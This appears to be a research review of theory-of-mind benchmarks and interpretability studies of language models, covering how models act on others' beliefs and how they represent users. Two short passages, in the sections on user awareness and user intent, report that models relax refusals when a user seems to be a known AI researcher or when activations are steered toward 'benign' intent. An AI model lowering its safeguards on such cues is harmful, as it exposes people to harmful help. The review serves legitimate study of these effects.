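Most theory-of-mind tests measure only whether a system can report what others believe. A robot vacuum could do well on them by correctly reporting that its owner thinks it is in its dock, yet still drive into her path in a dark hallway. Newer tests give language models tasks that require acting on what others believe.

### Predicting a move and responding to it

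Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, or to identify the beliefs and intentions behind it. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They measure the second by regret, the reward an agent misses by not responding to its partner in the best way:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

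Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is what an agent with the best possible policy against this partner would have earned.

In their simplest experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, paper wins every round. Random play averages 0, so its regret is 1 per round. The researchers also asked the models to predict the partner's moves, and calculated the regret a player would have had if it responded perfectly to those predictions.

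| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round, acting on the predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Q-learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves but did hardly better than random play. Playing at random is the safest strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but it makes no sense against one who always plays rock.

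By this measure, the Q-learning program has excellent functional theory of mind, although it doesn't represent anyone's beliefs. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by what an agent achieves, not how. High regret therefore shows that a model isn't using what it can predict, but a model could achieve low regret without representing minds.

### What someone knows and what they will do

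*SimpleToM* (2024) looks for a similar gap using short stories. Suppose a carton of milk in a shop has gone sour, and Priya takes it to the till. A model would have to answer three kinds of question:

- Does Priya know that the milk is sour?
- Will she pay for it or complain?
- She pays for it. Was that reasonable?

The right answers are that Priya doesn't know, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable. The story doesn't state what she knows, so a reader has to infer it from her being unable to taste the milk through the carton. Language models could often identify what a character knew but then mispredicted or misjudged the character's actions. A model that calls Priya's purchase unreasonable is judging her by what the reader knows. The question about whether paying was reasonable is the most indirect, because the model has to work out what she knows and what she would therefore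 do without being asked about either.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites clinical evidence that some people also correctly identify others' beliefs but fail to use them when predicting behaviour. The same gap in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model has no understanding of the beliefs it correctly identifies.

### Does GPT-4o have one theory of mind or many?

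If a model understands how beliefs and desires cause actions, its answers to related questions should be consistent with each other. A benchmark that scores each answer separately can't test this, because a collection of narrow rules could produce the same answers. The network that learned taxi routes had a similar problem. Its individual predictions were good, but together they implied an impossible street map.

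Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested for this kind of consistency. In their first task, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one contains, and he likes one or both fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probability it gave to each container.

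GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a program that weighs beliefs, desires and effort, much as inverse planning does. But the test was easy, because walking to the basket makes sense for only 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, those in which Jason thinks the basket contains something he likes and the box doesn't. A program that always answered "box" agreed with GPT-4o less well, so GPT-4o had correctly predicted at least some of these exceptions.

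The second task has the same structure but is set at a film festival, and waiting replaces walking. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours and is action, romance or both. If GPT-4o applied the same principles in both settings, its answers in one should predict its answers in the other.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
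| Beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. Some difference between the settings would be reasonable, since an 85-minute wait may put people off more than a short walk. Muchovej and colleagues chose not to use human answers as the standard, because a model could have a consistent theory that differs from ours, so we don't know how high people's correlations would be.

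The third test checked for consistency within a single setting. Suppose GPT-4o is told that Jason thought the basket held apples and the box held oranges, and that he walked to the basket. It infers that he likes only apples. Given those beliefs and that desire, it should predict that he will walk to the basket. If it predicts the box, its explanation doesn't account for what he did. GPT-4o was not fully consistent in either setting. It also failed a stricter test, which used Bayes' rule to calculate what its own predictions implied about Jason's mind. The researchers conclude that its predictions and explanations are unrelated, but imperfect consistency doesn't establish that.

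Muchovej and colleagues first presented the study in 2025, but they ran the tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They tested no other model and leave open whether newer ones would do better. No one seems to have published a repeat with a newer model.

### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* reverses the Sally-Anne task. The model has to give a character a belief by moving people and objects between rooms. One goal is that Olivia is in the cafeteria and believes the laptop is in the break room, when it is in reception. The model could bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

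Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, and some combine up to three of these problems. The researchers built the 600 tasks on ExploreToM, the program that tracks what every character believes, and 440 of the tasks required at least one false belief. For each task, they also generated a story that led to the same result and asked the models questions about it. The table gives the percentage of the 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed, both as tasks and as questions about a story.

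| | All questions answered correctly | Goal achieved by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| People | not tested | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much better at answering questions than at acting, but GPT-5 was about equally good at both. GPT-5 achieved 74 goals for which it got a question wrong in the matching story, and failed to achieve 62 for which it answered correctly. One reason may be that an agent can choose a simple sequence of events when it acts, while the questions are about a sequence that a program chose.

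The human scores come from 40 online participants who had passed two practice tasks. They dragged pictures between rooms and had one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so their average isn't the best people can do. When the goals involved only true beliefs, people, GPT-5 and Claude 3 Haiku all succeeded nearly 90% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku achieved only one of the 440 false-belief goals, so planning for true beliefs is a weak test of theory of mind.

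The characters also obey every instruction and do nothing by themselves. Real people might refuse to go to the cafeteria, or come back early.

### Choosing the same word without communicating

A Schelling point is an option people choose when they must coordinate without communicating, because each expects the other to choose it. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find a Schelling point that depends on what each player knows.

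Two copies of a model play together. In one game, the first is told that it is a tailor and the second that it is a surgeon. Both see the words "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle" in random order, and they win if they pick the same one. They also know which of them knows the other's job. The researchers expected a different choice in each condition:

- If both know each other's jobs, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
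- If only the tailor knows the other's job, they should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no way to know that a word about tailoring would be relevant.
- If neither knows the other's job, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

The study covered 14 models, mostly small open-weight ones, with 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game in the first two conditions. Most of the others did so in only about 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. This is better than guessing, since two players choosing at random would both pick a particular word about 6% of the time.

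When neither player knew the other's job, most models failed almost every game. A prompt telling them to think about what each player knew typically raised their success rate to between 10% and 30%. Without the prompt, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in these games.

The study has no human baseline, which is a serious gap because the right choice in this game is whatever the players can expect each other to choose. "Bicycle" is a sensible prediction, but nobody has checked whether people would choose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have given it an advantage.

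### Coordinating in a simulated house

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) put teams of two to four agents in a simulated 3D house. Each agent had private information, was barred from some rooms and could send only a few messages. In one task, an agent knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 but could not enter the kitchen to put it there. It worked on other jobs for 15 turns before telling anyone. By then, a second agent had guessed cabinet 40, and a third had put the frame there.

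A team solves a task if everything ends up in the right state. Afterwards, the program asks the agents what their partners know. The test has 300 tasks, half of them in a "hard" set. The study's headline result is that all seven models scored 0% for acting on the hard set but averaged 45% for reporting beliefs. These figures aren't comparable, because the 0% counts only tasks that a model solved in all three attempts, while the 45% is an average over single attempts. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 1 in 8,000 chance of solving it three times in a row, if its attempts are independent. The table uses single-attempt averages for both acting and reporting beliefs.

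| Model | Standard, acting | Standard, reporting | Hard, acting | Hard, reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

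Even with comparable figures, the gap is large on the hard tasks, but there is no gap on average on the standard tasks. The way the researchers made the hard tasks probably contributes to this difference. A coding agent wrote all the tasks after seeing examples, and models had failed to act on 90% of the examples for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. The process did not also favour tasks with difficult questions about beliefs, so we can't use the hard set to estimate how large the gap usually is.

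The scores are also uncertain. Their error margins are the size expected from about 40 tasks in each set, not 150, and Juneja and colleagues counted missing runs as failures for the last three models. They report no human baseline.

### Why a model might not use what it knows

A model that fails to act on someone's belief might lack the necessary knowledge about minds, have the knowledge but not apply it unless asked, or apply it and still plan badly. For the stronger models, the evidence best supports bad planning as the explanation.

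Missing knowledge can't explain why Llama 2 70B barely does better than break even against a partner whose moves it predicts 97% of the time. It also doesn't explain why, in the belief-inducing tasks, GPT-5 answered no more of the questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro but achieved more than twice as many goals. Missing knowledge better explains how the small models played the word game. When Rocca and colleagues told these models to reason about the other player, the models often contradicted the prompt, for example by assuming that the surgeon knew the tailor's job. GPT-4o's inconsistent answers about Jason also suggest that a model can have enough knowledge for one question but not for a closely related one.

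Researchers can test whether a model fails to apply its knowledge by giving it that knowledge directly. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner's next move would be in rock, paper, scissors, its regret fell from 0.44 to 0.24 per round, still almost three times that of the Q-learning program. Adding an instruction to maximise reward lowered it to 0.15. Even with the prediction, the model didn't reliably choose the winning move. In the word game, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with a reminder to think about what each player knew. The reminder contained no new facts, so the model must have had the relevant information and failed to use it.

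EnactToM provides some evidence about planning. It kept only tasks that agents could solve when everyone had all the private information, so moving around the house and handling objects weren't the main obstacles. When it allowed the agents' private notes to include coordination advice, such as whom to ask and whom to tell, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. It also attributes 37 of the 40 failures it examined to poor coordination, including messages sent too late or to the wrong agent. However, deciding whom to tell requires both planning and a grasp of what others know, so this evidence doesn't fully separate the two.

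Reasoning before acting can improve a model's choices without improving its predictions. When Mixtral reasoned step by step in rock, paper, scissors, its regret fell from 0.88 to 0.65, but its accuracy at predicting its partner's moves also fell, from 60% to 34%. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length, had a regret of 0.07 against partners that never changed their move, but it predicted only 64% of those moves correctly, so it acted better than it could have by relying on its stated predictions.

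The same model did much worse in two of three games when the partner's moves depended on the model's. In rock, paper, scissors, its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the Q-learning program. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, its regret was 4.79, compared with 0.25. It predicted 89% of the partner's moves in that game, but it also had to plan for how betraying the partner would change the partner's later moves. In reinforcement learning terms, the partner is part of the transition function. In the third game, which rewards coordination, the model did better than the Q-learning program.

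Training on theory-of-mind questions doesn't necessarily teach a model to reason about beliefs. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), reinforcement learning on such questions taught models with 7 billion parameters to track beliefs in clear steps, and this reasoning carried over to other tests. Models with 3 billion or fewer also became accurate, but their written reasoning became shorter and less meaningful. Ordinary training on correct answers often worked as well as reinforcement learning, even though it didn't teach the models to write out any reasoning.

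## Do language models represent the person they are talking to?

The narrator of a false-belief story reports what each character sees and does, but a chatbot has only its user's messages as evidence about the user. If someone asks, "How many days of antibiotics will clear up my cold?", a careful reader can infer that they want to feel better and that they falsely believe antibiotics cure colds, even though the message states neither.

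A model can often also guess the writer's traits, such as age or education, from the vocabulary and topics of the message. These traits seldom change during a conversation. Beliefs and intentions are different, because a belief has specific content that can be true or false, and an intention concerns what the person wants right now. A model could guess every user's age correctly and still fail to detect the mistake about antibiotics.

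### Reading and changing a user's traits

In an early example of this work, Chen and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to read a user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. They also built a dashboard that let users change the model's representation of them.

Many later studies also used probes, often trained on prompts in which the user's traits were obvious. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that such probes may not work on real conversations. They trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored about 0.7 on them.

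Nobody has a record of what a model has inferred about a real user, so Holmov and colleagues used the model's own answers as labels. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. This gives a set of probabilities, b, for each of 13 attributes.
2. A learned matrix, A, compresses the model's activations at the end of the conversation, h, from 4,096 numbers to 128: v = Ah.
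3. A copy of the model sees the question but not the conversation. A second matrix, B, adds the compressed information to the copy's activations, h′, which become h′ + Bv.
4. Training adjusts A and B, but not the model, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between b and the copy's answers.

The copy gets information about this user only through the 128 numbers, so researchers can edit those numbers and see what changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing them from one value of an attribute towards another, such as from male to female, changed the model's answer 78% of the time. The same kind of edit to the full activations did so 21% of the time, and a random edit 13%. The method was not very precise, since answers about the other 12 attributes also changed 37% of the time. In one example, lowering the user's apparent income made the model recommend cheaper travel.

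These results concern the model's assumptions about the user, which may be wrong. When Holmov and colleagues decoded the average of the 128 numbers, they got a middle-income European man with no political leanings for all three models.

Frontier models also change their behavior depending on who the user seems to be. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. The effects vary by model and by researcher.

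### What the user wants

Holmov and colleagues studied 13 user attributes, including whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. When they pushed Llama's estimate of intent towards "benign", its refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Changing the user's apparent gender had about as little effect as a random edit. They conclude that refusal depends partly on how the model represents the user.

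But a model has to judge a stranger's intent largely from the request, so the edit may have changed how harmful the request seemed. The direction for intent was also nearly the same as the directions for a hostile manner, distrust of AI and low tolerance for errors, so the model may have only a general impression that a conversation is friendly or hostile.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied the finer distinction between wanting recognition and wanting criticism when showing the model something one has made, such as a birdhouse. Both versions of a message end with the same sentence, and only the words before it reveal what the person wants. Kwon trained probes on some phrasings, tested them on others, and compared them with a program that only counted words. In some messages the sender stated the preference. In others the context implied it, because the object was a birthday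 present or was going into a portfolio. Another set of messages implied that the sender wanted either a sympathetic listener or a solution. The table shows the percentage of messages classified correctly, with ranges across models.

| What the sender wants | How the message conveys it | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or criticism | stated | 100 | 48 |
| Recognition or criticism | implied | 87–95 | 65 |
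| Sympathy or a solution | implied | 71–86 | 57 |

The results for implied intentions are harder to interpret because Kwon decided that a birthday present calls for recognition and a portfolio for criticism, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing gifts from professional work. Kwon did rule out the simpler explanation that the probe was detecting warmth. A probe trained on warm messages could still distinguish the two intentions in neutral ones, although its accuracy was only 63% in one model and 83% in another. A probe trained only on stated preferences also correctly classified all 23 handwritten messages that stated no preference, but Kwon wrote those messages too.

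The models did not always act on this information. When people wanted only recognition, Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback about a third of the time. Two of the other five models had the same problem. Stating the person's wishes in the prompt raised Qwen's success rate from 65% to 93%, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

Adding a pattern for "wants recognition" to Qwen's activations raised the rate to 98%, but it also suppressed criticism that people had asked for. In the two Qwen models with the problem, the share of such requests that received feedback fell from about 80% to about 10%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 68% to 42%. Kwon argues that the pattern represents an intention because it points in a very different direction from a pattern fitted to feedback itself, but adding it to the Qwen models still had much the same effect as turning feedback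 off. For sympathy and solutions, the corresponding edits worked no better than random ones.

People also make requests indirectly, such as by saying "It's cold in here" when they want someone to shut the window. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 48 models on questions about ten kinds of indirect or context-dependent meaning. After accounting for differences between the models, they found no clear difference in accuracy between these questions and theory-of-mind questions, but their estimate was very uncertain. Such scores show that a model can choose the right interpretation when asked, but Kwon's results suggest it may not use that interpretation in an ordinary reply.

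### Acknowledging a false belief

The Knowledge and Belief Evaluation (KaBLE) tests how models handle beliefs that people state outright. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced it in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and published a larger study of 24 models in 2025. The test has 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. In one task, the questions have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is true in half the questions and false in the rest. The right answer is always yes, because the question is about the speaker's belief.

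According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a speaker's belief when it was false than when it was true. For third-person statements such as "Mary believes that X", the drop was only 1.6%. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that the newer models were 95% accurate on false beliefs attributed to a third person and 62.6% accurate on the speaker's own.

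James Zou, who led the study, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user says he believes that people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth and doesn't answer the question. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user.

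The third-person scores suggest another explanation, that the models can separate belief from fact but treat a user's false statement as something to correct. Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this on ten open-weight models in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* by adding instructions that required or forbade fact-checking. The table shows the average percentage of false claims for which the models correctly confirmed the speaker's attitude.

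| The speaker's words | No instruction | Must fact-check | Must not fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe" and similar phrases | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. When the models checked the claim in their reasoning, their accuracy on false claims was 25.1%, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. The results for doubt also fit. The models were more likely to confirm that a speaker doubted a claim if the claim was false, which is when the doubt is correct.

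An instruction not to check facts might also help by making the models more agreeable, because the right answer is always yes. Nguyen and Salim partly addressed this possibility by reducing a model's attention to the claim while it answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. The model's accuracy fell only from 83% to 80% when it was asked whether the false claim was true, so it had not simply started to say yes. The other nine models showed little or no clear improvement.

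Models' failures on KaBLE's first-person questions are therefore weak evidence that they can't represent a user's belief. Passing is weak evidence that they can, because a model can answer correctly by repeating the user's sentence. Repetition isn't enough for the question about antibiotics, because its writer never states the mistaken belief.

### James and the World Cup final

A model can also make the opposite mistake and accept someone's false belief as fact. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on other models, and had it investigate both errors. The 2026 World Cup final was in New Jersey. The experiment tells a model that James believes it is in Los Angeles, then asks it to complete one of two sentences:

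- In reality, the final is held in ____.
- James thinks the final is held in ____.

A model is wrong if it completes the first with "Los Angeles", which is what James believes, or the second with "New Jersey", which is the fact. An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right place a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

Mechanist ranked the attention heads in Pythia-1B by how strongly small changes to their weights affected the correct answers, then set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero. The table shows the percentage of each kind of question the model answered correctly.

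| Change to the model | What is true | What James believes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 86 |
| One head in layer 4 masked | 71 | 34 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 masked | 21 | 100 |

The model's predictions of ordinary text hardly changed, and masking random heads had little effect. Mechanist found similar heads in other model families, though larger models usually relied on more heads to state the fact despite James's belief.

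Wang and colleagues interpret these as separate mechanisms for the model's own beliefs and other people's. The scores also fit a simpler explanation. Los Angeles appears in the prompt and New Jersey does not, so the head in layer 4 may help the model repeat a place from the text. The other three may help it override that place with what it learned in training. Without those three, the model would then nearly always say "Los Angeles", which is right for every question about James and wrong for most questions about reality. The lookbacks described earlier tie information to particular characters, but a prompt with only one believer doesn't test whether these heads do the same.

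The order in which these abilities emerged fits both explanations. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-1B could report the stated belief well, but its ability to state the fact despite that belief grew gradually over the remaining 141,000 steps.

Mechanist also corrected errors by using a probe to identify which kind of question the model was answering, then amplifying the matching heads. On new facts, this raised Pythia-1B's overall accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points for a hint in the prompt. The probe's success shows that the model's activations distinguish questions about reality from questions about James, but not that they represent what James believes.

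Nearly all the commercial models' errors were of the second kind. In a multiple-choice version, GPT-5.4 always stated the facts correctly but got the character's belief right only 49% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55% on beliefs and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69%. Wang and colleagues call this version a stress test, and its format probably explains much of the difficulty. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a tiny model, scored over 99% on beliefs in the sentence-completion version, and GPT-5.4 rarely fails simple false-belief stories.

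### People or kinds of text?

A model might have learned only which replies suit which kinds of text. For example, people who ask about taking antibiotics for a cold are often told that antibiotics don't work on viruses, and a model could learn this pairing without representing what the writer believes.

This would explain some of the results well. "I believe that X" looks like an invitation to discuss X, whereas "Mary believes that X" looks like the start of a comprehension exercise. Trott and colleagues found another case where wording alone changes the answer, in the effect of "John thinks".

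Kwon's results do not fit the simplest version of this account, in which particular words trigger particular replies. Kwon's probes could identify what senders wanted even in phrasings they had not been trained on, where word counts failed. Holmov and colleagues' edits also changed the models' replies to the same text, so the models must have an internal estimate of something about the user or the conversation that affects their replies.

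That estimate could still be a classification of the text, such as "a hostile conversation" or "someone showing off their work", rather than a representation of the writer. For intentions, the difference may be small. If a model groups messages by what their writers want, even when the wording is unfamiliar and the writers don't state what they want, it represents something about those writers' intentions.

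The difference is larger for beliefs. If a model represents what a user believes about antibiotics, changing that representation should change every prediction that depends on it, such as whether the user will ask a doctor for a prescription, just as it should for characters in stories. None of these experiments edited a model's representation of a particular user belief and checked such predictions. Training on users' replies, as in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, rewards a model for some predictions of this kind, whether or not it makes them by representing beliefs.
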